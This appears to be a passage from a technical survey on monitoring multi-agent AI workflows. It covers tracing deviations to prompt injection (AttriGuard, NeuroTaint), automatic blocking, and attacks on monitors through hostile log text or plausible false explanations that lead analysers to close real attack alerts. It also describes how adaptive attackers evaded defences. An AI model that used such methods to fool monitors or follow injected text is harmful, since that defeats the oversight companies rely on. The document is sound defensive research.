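Findings can leave out intent even when they need to be prioritised, because the first decision is usually whether to stop the activity. Anthropic lists four possible causes of a dangerous action: an overeager agent, an honest mistake, a prompt injection, or a model pursuing a goal of its own. It blocks the action in all four cases. Despite the claim to evaluate intent, Carignan agrees that intent matters to the investigation but doesn't affect the need to stop the damage. Motive matters later, for instance when a company is considering disciplining an employee. By then investigators can interview people and examine other systems.

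### Evidence status and impact

Suppose an agent makes a change that could take the company's whole production system offline. The impact is severe, but the evidence that the agent skipped approval is weak because the approval log was down at the time. In another run, two independent logs confirm that the agent did the risk assessment before the policy check, which is the wrong order. The evidence is strong, but both checks passed and the consequences are minor.

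Combining impact and evidence into a single score would hide the difference between the two findings. On an invented scale, the first might have an impact of 9 and evidence of 0.2, and the second an impact of 2 and evidence of 0.9. Multiplying impact by evidence gives both a score of 1.8. But someone should look for the first finding's approval immediately, while the second finding can wait for the next workflow review.

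Brömme would let a team that needs one ranking sort findings by impact, with evidence status displayed beside it. This keeps the severe case near the top, though it may also fill the top of the list with alarming findings that have little evidence. The standard method, multiplying probability by harm, would require evidence status to be a probability. Brömme insists that it isn't, and the calculation for missing records showed how much such a probability depends on rates that few companies know.

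Brömme's definition of impact causes a smaller problem, because it includes both potential consequences and "escalation priority". Priority normally depends on the evidence too, so including it would again mix consequences with evidence. Using the impact field for consequences alone would be safer.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a similar separation, using two scales from 0 to 10. The first measures how severe the harm was. Overwriting a scratch file scores 0, deleting rows from a production database scores 7, and leaking a company's entire source code scores 10. The second measures how explicitly the user had asked for the action, so it concerns authorisation rather than strength of evidence. But the first scale has fixed examples, which Brömme's impact field lacks.

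### Revising a finding

Brömme suggests five statuses for a finding: provisional, corroborated, resolved, superseded and withdrawn. The paper doesn't define them, but they might work as follows. At 16:12 the monitor issues the finding about the missing approval as provisional, and the security team suspends the agent. At 16:30 the analyst on duty confirms they approved nothing, so the finding becomes corroborated. The next morning an administrator discovers that a second analyst approved the call at 15:55 through a backup server not connected to the monitor.

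The first finding wrongly assumed that the log would have captured an approval. The monitor marks the finding as superseded and issues a new one, an evidence-path anomaly about the unconnected server. The earlier finding stays in the history, as an earlier state does when a late record corrects it. Erasing the finding would make the suspension appear to have had no cause, when it was reasonable given what the team knew at 16:12.

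*An Evidence Model for Agentic Processes* treats an audit agent's finding as another claim that needs checking, even when every version is kept, because a compromised auditor could issue a well-formed but false finding. It recommends using separate signing keys and having people regularly check a sample of findings against the original records.

### Who may stop the agent

Brömme's monitor reports deviations and leaves any action to a layer with its own authority. A planned follow-up would cover responses, from requiring fresh authorisation to ending the run. One reason for the separation is that a finding based on weak evidence can still be useful, while stopping a workflow on weak evidence may cause the damage the company wanted to avoid. Another is that if the monitor could block actions itself, an attacker could halt legitimate work by feeding it false evidence.

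*Agent Status Protocol (ASP)* (Gosmar, Coin and colleagues, 2026) proposes a message format that supports this division. A monitoring agent that suspects a problem marks another agent as "under review". A separate coordinator compares the alert with other information, then quarantines the agent, restricts it or returns it to normal. The suspect agent can't clear the mark itself, and the server records who set each state. The proposal also allows a simpler arrangement in which one guardrail quarantines an agent directly. The paper is an early draft without experiments.

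The response can also be narrower than a shutdown. *Agent-ZTA* (2026) gives each branch of a workflow a normal, restricted or "jail" mode, and warns that jail mode isolates nothing unless the surrounding software enforces it. *Airlock* (2026) compared full quarantine with a selective cut in tests where rogue behaviour could spread between agents. Both kept every run clean, but the selective cut preserved more work in the harshest setting.

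Claude Code's auto mode takes the opposite approach and blocks actions immediately. A fast filter examines each action that the simpler permission rules haven't already settled, and a slower check reviews whatever the filter flags. Together they wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real tool calls. A wrongly blocked agent usually needs one retry, because it can look for another way to do the task. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the system falls back to manual approval. In August 2026 Anthropic began making auto mode the default on several of its plans.

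The strongest argument for automatic blocking is that people do poorly when they have to decide instead. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work through a coding session in which one approval request contained a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% refused it, while Anthropic's auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers had less reason to be careful because they weren't working on their own projects, and Anthropic was testing its own product. Even so, having a person decide on every finding may add delay without much protection. An automatic rule that the company has approved in advance could serve as the separate authority instead.

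Uncertainty also needs different handling in blocking and reporting. In *MetaPermit* (2026), a language model rates whether a tool call directly serves the user's request, is a prerequisite, gives optional support or is misaligned. If the software can't read the model's answer, it records the call as high-risk and misaligned, with incomprehensible intent. That is a cautious default for deciding whether to allow a call, but the same record would be false in a finding, because a formatting error is not evidence about anyone's intent. Brömme's monitor should record such a result as Unknown.

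A wrong block can also be hard to recover from. Ahad and colleagues ran agents protected by AttriGuard on 14 tasks in which outside text sometimes contradicted the user. In those cases, AttriGuard cut unauthorised outcomes from 24.3% of runs to 2.9%. After 12 of 13 blocked unauthorised actions, the agent still did what the user had asked. But AttriGuard also blocked nine authorised actions, and the agent never completed the user's request after any of them.

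In the running example, the gateway should probably hold any privileged call that arrives without a signed approval. The rule is precise, the gateway can check it before any harm occurs, and a wrong decision only delays the call while someone finds the analyst. It is better to report a vague suspicion that an agent has strayed from its task than to block the agent, unless its next action would be irreversible.

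The monitor also has to keep working after a block. In the version of AttriGuard that Ahad and colleagues tested, an intervention could cause the next group of tool calls to skip the usual check. This happened to 18 of 168 privileged calls, and two of the 18 carried out the unauthorised action.

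## Tracing a deviation back to injected content

The origin field was empty in the finding about the 16:10 call, although Agent A had read the document with the suspicious passage and written to Agent B before the call. That sequence alone does not show that the passage caused the call. The monitor should report a possible link only if there is evidence that the passage could have reached the agent that made the call. Reporting the passage as the cause also requires evidence that the agent would have acted differently without it.

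### Why order and similar wording are weak evidence

Every run of this workflow starts with an external document, so every privileged call comes after one, whatever the reason for the call. The suspicious passage makes this run unusual, but agents also skip steps without being attacked, and they will sometimes do so in runs that include a suspicious document.

Similar wording has the same weakness. A document about a cloud setting and a call that changes that setting will share terms because they concern the same job, even if Agent B ignored the passage.

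Counting cases across many runs can also mislead. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) examines how malicious content reached agents in 24,000 recorded test runs. In 84.9% of the successful attacks, the content had arrived in a response from a service. But the test's designers had put it there in 84.6% of the tasks that could be classified, so the figure mostly reflects how they built the test rather than how dangerous services are. After adjustment for the type of attack and behaviour, the odds ratio was 1.15, with an interval from 0.63 to 2.02. The interval includes 1, which would mean no difference between routes, so the data don't show that either route is more dangerous.

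### The minimum for an origin hypothesis

Brömme allows a finding to name a possible origin only if the monitor has three things:

- It can identify an untrusted source. In this case, it has the document's digest and a record of where the document came from.
- It has evidence that the content reached the acting agent or spread towards it. Software often passes only part of a long file to the model, so the record should show that Agent A received the passage itself. Something from the passage must then have travelled on to Agent B.
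- The path is compatible in time. If Agent B requested the privileged call before Agent A's message arrived, the message can't explain the request.

Similar wording can strengthen such a path but can't replace it. When all three conditions hold, the monitor may report a source-associated deviation, but this doesn't establish the cause.

The caution is justified because harmless content can meet the same conditions. If the document also contained an ordinary description of the fault, that description reached Agent B by the same route at the same time. The three conditions rule out impossible origins, but they aren't enough to identify the actual origin among those that remain.

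### AttriGuard: asking the agent again

*AttriGuard* presents a test that runs before each tool call takes effect. It relies on the idea that if the user's request is the reason for a call, the agent should still propose it when outside text has lost its power to give orders. The test has four steps:

1. **Hold the call.** The agent proposes a call, and AttriGuard stops it from running for the moment.
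2. **Rewrite the outside text.** A second language model rewrites everything the agent has received from its tools. It turns structured data, which can resemble a tool call, into sentences. It also turns commands into reports, so "You should send the report" becomes "The text states that the report should be sent." A stricter setting also weakens claims that an action is necessary.
3. **Ask again.** The agent's own model receives the user's request, its earlier actions and the rewritten text, then proposes its next calls. The earlier actions stay exactly as they were, so that small differences in planning don't build up into a different run.
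4. **Compare.** The original call goes ahead if the new proposals include an identical one. If the tool is the same but the inputs differ, a language model judges whether the call fits the user's task. AttriGuard blocks the call if the judge objects or if the tool no longer appears.

In the running example, an instruction to skip the approval would become a report that the text contains an instruction to skip it. If Agent B then asked for approval instead of proposing the privileged call, the call would fail the test.

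The quantity that the test tries to approximate is the control effect of the outside text on a call c at step t:

CE_t(c) = log p_t(c) − log p_t⁰(c)

Here p_t(c) is the probability that the agent proposes the call after reading the original text, and p_t⁰(c) is the probability after reading a version that informs the agent but doesn't steer it. If the probability falls from 80% to 8%, the control effect is log 10, or about 2.3. The effect is zero if the probability doesn't change.

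Commercial models often don't reveal these probabilities, so as a rough substitute AttriGuard queries the model once and checks whether it proposes the call again. A call that the agent proposes half the time with either version of the text has a control effect of zero, but it could be missing from the second answer half the time. AttriGuard used the models' least random setting to limit this problem, but there was still some variation between runs.

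### How well AttriGuard worked

The main test used 92 tasks from AgentDojo and 882 pairings of a task with an attacker's goal. The researchers tried four standard wordings of the attack on four models. They excluded tasks in which the user lets outside text fully determine the action, such as "Complete the to-do list in this file." The exclusion is reasonable because a causal test can't distinguish an attacker's item on that list from a genuine one, but companies do give agents such tasks.

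The table compares AttriGuard with an undefended agent and with CaMeL, which plans the work before the agent reads any outside data. Success rates under attack are averages over the four wordings, but the times are from only one wording.

| Model | Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack | Seconds per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | None | 16.9% | 57.6% | 42.7% | 11 |
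| Gemini 2.5 Flash | CaMeL | 0% | 38.0% | 42.5% | 165 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | AttriGuard | 0% | 67.4% | 52.3% | 32 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | None | 15.5% | 59.8% | 47.7% | 14 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | CaMeL | 0% | 37.0% | 39.3% | 105 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | AttriGuard | 0% | 54.3% | 48.0% | 41 |

AttriGuard stopped every attack with much less overhead than CaMeL, although tasks still took about three times as long as without a defence. The agent's input roughly doubled on Llama but barely rose on Gemini, because the undefended Gemini agent had used extra text carrying out the attackers' tasks.

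The zeros apply to attacks with fixed wording. The researchers also ran an automated attacker that knew how the defence worked and could try up to 200 times on each of 61 cases. It succeeded in four cases on Gemini and six on Llama. Against the other defences tested this way, it succeeded in 15 to 50 cases.

All the successful attacks on AttriGuard aimed to make the agent visit a particular website. The injected text only had to hint that more information was available there, because looking it up could plausibly help with the user's task. The text did not have to give an order, so the rewriting had little to weaken. A call can therefore pass the test even though an attacker's text prompted it.

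In a less favourable outside test, Ahad and colleagues ran AttriGuard on 24 constructed cases, 240 times on authorised calls and 240 times on matching unauthorised ones. It blocked 47.1% of the authorised calls and 36.3% of the unauthorised ones. The result gives no sign that blocked calls were more likely to be unauthorised. It also doesn't show that AttriGuard does worse than chance, because the uncertainty interval for the difference includes zero.

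The main weakness was that unauthorised calls could skip the judge by matching the second answer exactly. This happened with 138 unauthorised calls, compared with 70 authorised ones. The judge blocked 85% of the unauthorised calls that reached it, but also 66% of the authorised calls that did. Ahad and colleagues did not establish why the second answers matched so often. One possibility is that rewriting removes the command but keeps the facts, including an attacker's account number, which the agent may then use both times.

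### NeuroTaint: following content through the log

*Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Tang and colleagues, 2026) adapts taint tracking, which labels untrusted data in a program and tracks where it goes. The paper's system, NeuroTaint, audits a finished run from its log. The company first lists its sources, the tools whose output may contain an attacker's text, and its sinks, the tools that can do harm. In the running example, the document reader is a source and the privileged call is a sink.

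NeuroTaint builds a provenance graph, a map of where content came from and where it went. Each tool call is a node that holds the call's inputs, its session and the labels of any untrusted content. Each link between nodes records the content's source, how NeuroTaint found the connection and the confidence level. When an agent saves content to memory, the labels stay attached and return when an agent later retrieves it.

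At each sink, NeuroTaint looks for copied content, starting with the cheapest check:

1. **Marker.** NeuroTaint adds a unique code to the source's output and looks for it in the sink's inputs. This requires changing what the agent reads, so it can't be done on an old log.
2. **Shared text.** It finds the longest sequence that appears in the same order in both texts, allowing gaps, and divides its length by that of the shorter text. A result of 0.15 is enough.
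3. **Shared meaning.** A model converts both texts into lists of numbers that represent their meaning. A similarity of 0.60 counts as a match, or 0.85 for content retrieved from memory.
4. **Fragments.** It repeats the comparison of meaning on small pieces of the source, since one hostile sentence hardly affects the average meaning of a long page.

Text can also change an agent's decision without being copied. If the four checks find nothing, NeuroTaint replaces the source's output with a neutral placeholder, such as "No relevant information found," and assesses whether the agent would still have made the call.

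The paper is inconsistent about which model answers. In one example the agent runs again, but the printed prompt asks a separate model to predict what the agent would do. A prediction takes less compute than a rerun, but it doesn't establish how the agent would actually behave. Pakhomov and Nijkamp object to the same shortcut in other tools that explain agents' failures.

NeuroTaint also removes only one source at a time. Suppose a hostile document and a hostile note in memory would each be enough to make the agent skip the approval. The agent would still make the call if either one were removed, so NeuroTaint would attribute the call to neither. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) addresses such cases with Shapley values, which average a cause's effect over different combinations of the other causes. Here they would attribute half the effect to each source. The evidence for this method comes only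 from synthetic cases with known causes.

### What TaintBench measured

Cai and colleagues built TaintBench, a set of 400 scenarios across 20 agent frameworks. In half of them, untrusted content is meant to reach or influence the sink. They compared NeuroTaint with FIDES, an earlier system that treats a route from source to sink as strong evidence in itself. The agents ran on GPT-4.1-mini.

| Scenario | Number | Flagged by NeuroTaint | Flagged by FIDES |
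|---|---|---|---|
| Connected: copied text | 60 | 60 | 45 |
| Connected: paraphrased over several steps | 42 | 35 | 31 |
| Connected: carried between sessions or agents | 30 | 28 | 5 |
| Connected: influence without copying | 40 | 37 | 17 |
| Connected: other | 28 | 27 | 10 |
| Unconnected: same topic | 14 | 14 | 9 |
| Unconnected: other | 186 | 2 | 97 |

NeuroTaint found 93.5% of the connected cases and wrongly flagged 8% of the unconnected ones. It wrongly flagged every unconnected case in which the source and the sink concerned the same topic, a serious weakness that is not apparent from the overall rate. The running example could easily be such a case, since the document and the privileged call both concern cloud settings.

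The low rate for other unconnected cases may also be too favourable. The evaluation raised the threshold for shared meaning from 0.60 to 0.95 for what the paper calls "safe-control policies". If that term means the unconnected scenarios, the detector's setting depended on the correct answer, which a company wouldn't know in advance.

The evaluation takes the correct answer for each run from the scenario's design, without confirming that the injected content had an effect in that run. NeuroTaint's detection rate fell to 54.7% when Claude Opus 4.6 ran the agents. Cai and colleagues suggest that stronger models stopped some attacks before the sink. If so, some of the apparent misses were runs with nothing to detect.

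The audit averaged 0.25 seconds per run or similar unit. The influence check used 457 tokens per query, roughly a page of text.

### How the two methods differ

| | AttriGuard | NeuroTaint |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | Before each call | After the run |
| Access needed | Control over the agent's calls and the ability to query its model again | Tool inputs and outputs, memory records and any written reasoning |
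| Result | Whether a call recurs when all outside text is weaker | Which source connects to which call, and how |
| Typical miss | An attacker's goal that looks like part of the task | Content paraphrased several times |
| Typical false alarm | A legitimate call that changes between the two answers | A call on the same topic as the source |

AttriGuard can prevent harm, but it rewrites all outside text at once, so it can't identify the specific source that an origin hypothesis needs. NeuroTaint identifies a source, but the connection may be only a similarity in meaning. It therefore makes sense to use NeuroTaint to find candidate sources first, then test the most plausible one by removing it.

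### Paraphrase, memory and several agents

Suppose Agent A summarises the hostile passage as "This supplier's fixes don't need approval." The summary contains no command, so AttriGuard has little to weaken, and Agent B may propose the privileged call with or without the weakening. NeuroTaint is more likely to match the meaning, though it missed one in six cases of repeated paraphrase.

The agent's earlier reasoning creates a similar gap. When AttriGuard queries the agent again, it leaves earlier actions unchanged, including any reasoning the agent wrote alongside them. If the passage had led Agent B to write "no approval needed here" two steps earlier, that sentence would remain in the history and might lead the agent to make the same call again.

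When agents share memory, a deviation can appear days after the injection that caused it. If Agent A saves its summary of a hostile document on Monday and Agent B retrieves the summary on Thursday, Thursday's trace doesn't contain the document. The monitor needs the label saved with the summary to trace the deviation back to Monday. NeuroTaint's 28 detections out of 30 are encouraging, but they depend on the memory software keeping labels when agents edit or merge summaries. TaintBench also counts transfers between sessions and between agents together, so the result doesn't show how well NeuroTaint handles each.

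AttriGuard's design assumes a single agent. A company could apply it to Agent B by treating Agent A's message as outside text, but rewriting the message would also weaken Agent A's legitimate instructions. Agent B might then fail to repeat calls it was supposed to make.

To find out whether an injected passage caused Agent B's call, investigators have to remove the passage at the start and run the whole chain again. Testing each handover separately isn't enough. Even if the passage changed Agent A's message and that message prompted Agent B's call, Agent B might have made the same call if the message had lacked the injected part.

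### Running the chain again

Pakhomov and Nijkamp propose restoring a run to a saved point, changing only the history the agent receives, and letting the run continue. In the running example, investigators would do this in an isolated copy of the cloud system so that the agents can't change the production settings again.

Suppose they run the workflow 20 times with the passage and 20 times without it, and the agents skip the approval in 14 runs with it and one without. The rates are 70% and 5%. If the passage never makes an agent more careful, the estimated share of skips with the passage that would not have happened without it is:

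(0.70 − 0.05) / 0.70 ≈ 93%

These invented figures would be much stronger evidence than the order of events, but only if the copy behaves like the original. Pakhomov and Nijkamp tested this on 24 saved states, using a fixed program in place of a language model. Restored copies of each state always agreed with one another, but they diverged from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed at random 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The snapshots did not include the random number generator's position, and restoring it removed every difference.

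Agreement between copies therefore does not prove that they reproduce the original. Investigators should first rerun the case unchanged and compare the rerun with the log step by step, because the final scores in this test were the same even when the steps differed.

### What each result may add to a finding

Like a semantic analyser's assessment, results from both methods go in the support field as evidence claims.

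| Result | What the finding may say | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| AttriGuard blocks a call | The agent's model did not propose an acceptable match after the outside text was rewritten | Which document mattered, and whether the call was authorised |
| NeuroTaint finds copied content | Content from this document matches the call's inputs, by the stated method and score | Whether the agent made the call because of it |
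| NeuroTaint predicts influence | A judge model expected no such call without the document | What the agent would actually have done |
| Repeated runs differ | Agents skipped the approval in 14 of 20 runs with the passage and 1 of 20 without it | Whether the passage was decisive in the original run |

NeuroTaint and AttriGuard can produce different results without contradicting each other. For example, NeuroTaint may trace an account number to a document, while AttriGuard allows the payment because the user asked for it.

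The results also arrive at different times. The monitor could include an AttriGuard result with the provisional finding at 16:12, but that result wouldn't justify filling in the origin field. If a later audit traced the passage through Agent A's message to Agent B, the monitor could issue a new version of the finding that lists the document as a possible origin.

Even a convincing set of reruns is evidence about only one version of a model under the conditions tested. It doesn't establish who wrote the passage or why. An attacker may have planted it, a tester may have left it behind, or a supplier may have written it for customers whose policies allow such changes without approval. To distinguish these, investigators would need to check the document's edit history, identify the account that uploaded it and probably talk to the supplier.

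## When the observed content attacks the monitor

The suspicious passage in the external document may be aimed at Agent A, but the monitor receives it too. To judge whether the passage is hostile, a monitor often uses a semantic analyser, a component that interprets the meaning of text. The analyser is usually a language model, so it has the same difficulty as the agents in telling instructions from data.

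### An attack that breaks no rule

Suppose Agent A reads the document, as its job requires, and saves a summary in the case file. It has permission to write summaries and does so at the right point in the workflow. The summary includes a sentence carried over from the document and addressed to any system reviewing the run. The summary breaks none of the baseline's rules about who may do what, when and on whose authority.

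According to Brömme, such text can reach the analyser in an outside document, or a compromised agent can put it in a file or message that the agent is allowed to produce. In the second case, the agent can attack the monitor before doing anything the monitor could report.

Logs carry the same risk. *Agentic Cloud Decoys* (2026), which describes a system for investigating intruders who touch decoy cloud resources, assumes that attackers write part of the logs. For example, a client chooses the name of the file it requests and the text that identifies its software, and the cloud provider's log can contain both word for word. The log entry is authentic and accurate, so integrity checks pass.

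*Agent-Native Telemetry* (He and Yu, 2026) measured how often hostile log text misled agents diagnosing faults in a test cloud application. With ordinary text logs, Claude 3.5 Sonnet followed the planted instructions in 39 of 50 trials and wrongly cleared the incident. With structured logs, in which every value has a named field, it still did so in 31. Naming the fields gave little protection because the model still read the values. GPT-4o did slightly worse, but both models date from 2024.

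Newer models seem to better resist plain instructions in the content they observe. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) simulated the computer systems of a very large company and had two Google models triage the resulting security alerts. Fixed instruction-like text led Gemini 3.1 flash-lite to close one attack case that it would otherwise have kept open, but had no such effect on Gemini 4.

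An automated attacker that could revise its text after each verdict did better. Flash-lite wrongly closed 19 of 46 attack cases without any planted text, and the attacker got it to close 56% of the other 27 within eight attempts. Gemini 4 wrongly closed 4 of 28 cases without planted text. The attacker got it to close 17% of the other 24 on the first attempt, and no more by the fourth. The texts that worked were ordinary-sounding explanations of the suspicious activity rather than orders.

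Canale had instructed the models to treat every field as untrusted data. This may help a model ignore an order, but a false explanation already looks like data, and the model still has to assess whether it is true. The models also wrongly closed cases that contained no planted text, so an analyser can be wrong even when nobody is attacking it.

### From a wrong label to a wrong report

Hostile text can affect only some parts of a finding. The approval at 16:10 stays Unobserved whatever the document contains, because Brömme's matching compares fields by default and the approval log holds no signed record for that call. The danger comes from any rule that lets the analyser's output count towards the finding. The table gives three that a company might write.

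| Question for the analyser | Wrong answer | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Does the analyst's free-text comment cover this call? | "Yes" | False match: the approval becomes Observed and the monitor issues no finding |
| Is the document suspicious, so that the change needs a second approval? | "No" | Missing finding: the second approval never becomes due, so the monitor never looks for it |
| Did Agent B tell another agent to skip a step? | "Yes" | False accusation: the monitor reports Agent B, and the security team suspends an agent that did nothing wrong |

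The missing finding is probably the hardest to discover. The second approval never becomes due, so the due-event match ratio doesn't fall, and the only trace is one "not suspicious" label among thousands of similar ones. A false match leaves a record of the claim that supported it, so an auditor who reviews the approval can find the weak point.

An attacker can also gain from a false accusation. Suspending Agent B halts legitimate work, and the investigation occupies the security team while the attacker acts elsewhere.

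### What a read-only link protects

Brömme recommends that the monitored workflow have no authority over the monitor's baseline, configuration, credentials, stored evidence or running software. Data should pass only from the workflow to the monitor. Agent B then can't delete a finding or switch off a rule, because the link accepts no commands from it.

The link still has to carry the document for the monitor to read it. Any hostile text in it arrives by the permitted route and takes effect when the analyser interprets it. A company could close this route by sending only digests and fixed fields, but then the analyser could not tell whether the document contained an instruction to skip the approval.

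The link also gives little protection if the analyser can edit the monitor's settings. Brömme bans monitors from changing their own rules because of this danger. The link therefore needs further layers of defence.

### Capturing and normalising first

The first layer is to have ordinary software capture each record and convert it to a common form before any language model reads it. In the running example, this leaves surprisingly little for the analyser to interpret:

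| Step | What ordinary software can check | What someone has to read |
|---|---|---|
| External document | Source, arrival time, digest | Whether it contains instructions |
| Policy check | Result code, policy version | Usually nothing |
| Risk assessment | Author, time, the change it refers to | Whether the reasoning supports the rating |
| Human approval | Signature, role, digest of the call | Any conditions in the comments |
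| Privileged tool call | Tool, parameters, credential | Whether the call fits the task |
| Verification | Settings reported by the cloud provider | Explanations of a mismatch |

*Agentic Cloud Decoys* applies a similar division to cloud logs, separating the fields that the provider generates from those that the client supplies. The software that connects events never uses the client's text in raw form. Before the text reaches the language model, other software limits its length, neutralises special characters and marks where it begins and ends.

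He and Yu go further and keep free text out of the log. Their log contains typed records, such as a service changing from "ready" to "degraded", and refers to longer text only by its digest and location. An agent can request the text, which arrives inside markers that label it as untrusted. Planted instructions succeeded in none of 50 trials with either version of this design, although a true success rate of up to about 6% could produce that result.

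In 48 of the 50 trials, however, the agent never opened the free text, so the text could not have misled it. The other two trials are too few to judge the markers, which He and Yu describe as a mitigation and not a formal guarantee.

Skipping the free text didn't reduce accuracy in these tests. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's F1 score, which combines missed faults and false alarms, was 0.867 with structured logs and 0.953 with the new records and a service that selected the relevant ones. But the faults were events such as crashed services and slow connections, which typed records describe well. An instruction hidden in a supplier's document exists only as free text, so a monitor that never reads the document will miss it.

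The design also assumes that the software producing the records is trustworthy. If compromised, that software could sign a false typed record, even though a field limited to a few permitted values cannot contain an instruction.

*Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites an earlier study with a similar outcome. In that study, planted log entries led agents that manage computer systems to compromise those systems. Cleaning the entries according to their structure blocked the attacks without hurting normal performance.

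Another option is to filter hostile text before it reaches the analyser. In *Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy*, Koutidis, Kekatos and colleagues (2026) put an extra language-model filter in front of a model that analyses security alerts. They tested it on 200 hostile inputs and 1,000 ordinary log lines. The model alone recognised 25% of the hostile inputs, while the system with the filter caught 94.5% and wrongly blocked one ordinary line.

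The hostile inputs were harmful requests to chatbots, taken from general collections and placed inside realistic log entries. The test therefore provides little evidence of how well the filter handles text written to make an attack look routine. The filter is itself a language model reading hostile text, so it has the same weakness it is supposed to protect against.

Filtering also raised the median time per request from 0.31 to 14.14 seconds on a single desktop-class machine, because each accepted input needed three model calls in a row. Koutidis and colleagues conclude that the filter is too slow to control actions as they happen, though a 14-second delay matters less for a monitor that only reports. Using a small model to decide which inputs needed the full check cut the median to 0.18 seconds, but the system then caught only 58% of the hostile inputs.

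A monitor also needs a rule for inputs that the filter blocks, because in this design the main model never receives them. If the monitor issued no finding, an attacker could hide an activity by adding a crude injection that the filter was sure to catch. The monitor should instead mark any expectation that depended on the blocked text as Unknown and send the text to a person.

### Separating reading from acting

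The next layers isolate the analyser and remove its access to anything it could damage. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (2025) traces the idea to operating systems, where Provos and colleagues split a program into a privileged process and unprivileged ones that must go through a narrow interface. With AI agents, a quarantined agent reads untrusted text and a privileged agent chooses the actions.

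The paper prefers this separation to detecting injections or training models to resist them. Both alternatives often do well on fixed tests but fail against attackers who adapt. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) similarly says that marking untrusted text and training a model to give trusted instructions more weight only partially reduce the risk.

Stricter instructions can also make the analyser less accurate. *Illusions of Relevance* (2025) tested GPT-4o as a judge of how well passages answered a search query. A defensive prompt reduced the success rate of planted content, though the rate arguably remained high. The prompt also made the judge's scores agree less with those of human raters.

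In the running example, the isolated analyser would receive the document and a fixed question, such as whether the text contains an instruction for an agent to skip a step. It would have no access to the baseline, signing keys, stored evidence, past findings or tool gateway. If the document contained an instruction to exempt remediation-agent-02 from approval, the analyser could not carry it out, but it could still answer the question wrongly.

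Other designs have the same limit. In *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026), a low-privilege component reads documents and proposes actions. A separate component receives only labelled extracts and carries out the authorised actions. The paper does not assume that the extraction is perfect. CapScope, from *Authority Is Not a String* (2026), blocks any action that an agent's permissions don't cover, but it doesn't stop the model from following an injected instruction or misusing a permission it has. The analyser's permission to label content could be misused in the same way.

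*Twin Agent* (2026) compares two ways of limiting what passes from the reader to the actor. In a plan-first design, the privileged agent writes its plan before any agent reads untrusted material. The plan can't account for facts that emerge during the work unless the system allows replanning. This limitation is a drawback for an agent but mostly an advantage for a monitor, whose baseline should not change because of what a supplier's document contains.

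The other design lets the reader pass on a restricted version of what it found. Deciding what to keep is difficult because the reader may have a great deal of text and the privileged part may need only a small piece. This is easier for a monitor, whose analyser could return one label from a short list and the location of the passage. That limits what an attacker can pass through, although one wrong label can still suppress a finding.

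The analyser's instructions need as much protection as the baseline. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey of automated judging, describes a study in which attacks on the judge's instructions were more effective than attacks hidden in the judged text, by an average of 15 percentage points.

Isolation also has to cover any code that the analyser writes. *Parser-Free Querying of Security Logs* (2026) describes a tool in which a language model reads sample lines from a log and writes a program to search the rest. An attacker who influenced those lines could mislead the model into writing a program that skips certain entries, so a search of an approval log would return a wrong result even if the log were intact. The tool runs the code in a sandbox, which protects the surrounding system but doesn't make the result correct. For less trusted logs, the paper suggests having a person review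 each program before it searches critical sources, and generating several programs to compare their results.

Some companies will want the analyser to respond to attacks as well as describe them. Koutidis and colleagues limit it to six kinds of action, such as blocking a network address or stopping a process. The model supplies only the target, and ordinary software checks the target's format and builds the command. In a live exercise, the model sometimes gave an imprecise target or switched to a different action, and these controls caught both errors before any command was sent. An attacker can still influence which action and target the model chooses, so a well-formed command to block the wrong address might pass the checks. Brömme's monitor avoids this risk by leaving every response to a separate system.

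### How much the analyser's answer should count

As Brömme writes, "Isolation bounds authority, not trust." An isolated analyser can still cause a false match if the company's own policy lets its answer count as evidence. The remaining layers therefore concern how much weight that answer gets.

One safeguard is to keep the analyser's answer as a labelled claim, like the other assessments in a finding's support field. For an external document, the claim might read "no instruction to skip a step found", with a note that the document's author could have tried to mislead the analyser. This prevents the monitor from storing "the document is safe" as an established fact. People may still ignore the label, especially after seeing hundreds of correct answers.

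Written rules should then determine what effect the claim can have. Brömme requires such rules but doesn't specify their content. A sensible start would be to let the analyser add suspicion but not remove it. An answer of "suspicious" could start a review, but an answer of "harmless" could not close a finding or cancel an approval that is already due. If some documents require a second approval, the company could require it by default and waive it only when ordinary software confirms that the document came from a listed source. This would mean more reviews, and an attacker could add to them by planting text that merely looks suspicious.

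Canale's results support limiting in advance what the model can do. In the first set-up, the model reviewed every alert and could close any. Of 39 attacks that earlier stages had detected, flash-lite closed every alert for 17 and Gemini 4 did so for 12. A later design sent the riskiest alerts straight to analysts and let the model close the others only if it reported at least 90% confidence. In three simulated two-day periods, earlier stages detected 127 attacks, and 102 of them reached analysts regardless of the model's answer. Gemini 4 missed none of the other 25, but it missed four attacks in three new periods.

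The adaptive attacker tried to hide seven attacks in the later design and failed each time. It twice persuaded Gemini 4 to close an alert, but each attack had triggered another alert that the attacker couldn't influence. These results weren't due to the policy alone. Canale found that the largest improvement came from better detection before the model was involved, and all the tests ran in a simulation that favoured connecting evidence from many sources.

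The analyser's reported confidence is a poor basis for deciding how much weight to give its verdict. In the earlier set-up, Canale also tried a policy that let the model close an alert only if it reported at least 90% confidence and the alert's risk score was below 0.9. This cut the adaptive attacker's success rate against flash-lite from 56% to 30%, but the result doesn't show how much the confidence threshold contributed. The small models that Canale trained for triage reported 90% confidence in every answer, so the threshold had no effect on them. Canale suggests calculating confidence from something other than the model's text, such as the probability the model assigns to its verdict, but did not test this.

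Ordinary software can check some parts of an answer. In *PocketAgents* (2026), the software reads only the fields that an agent's report is supposed to contain, and marks a proposed target as "ungrounded" if it doesn't appear in the logs the agent read. This would catch an accusation against an agent that took no part in the run, but not a wrong conclusion about real events. None of the answers in Canale's main triage tests cited an event missing from the evidence, yet the models closed many real attacks.

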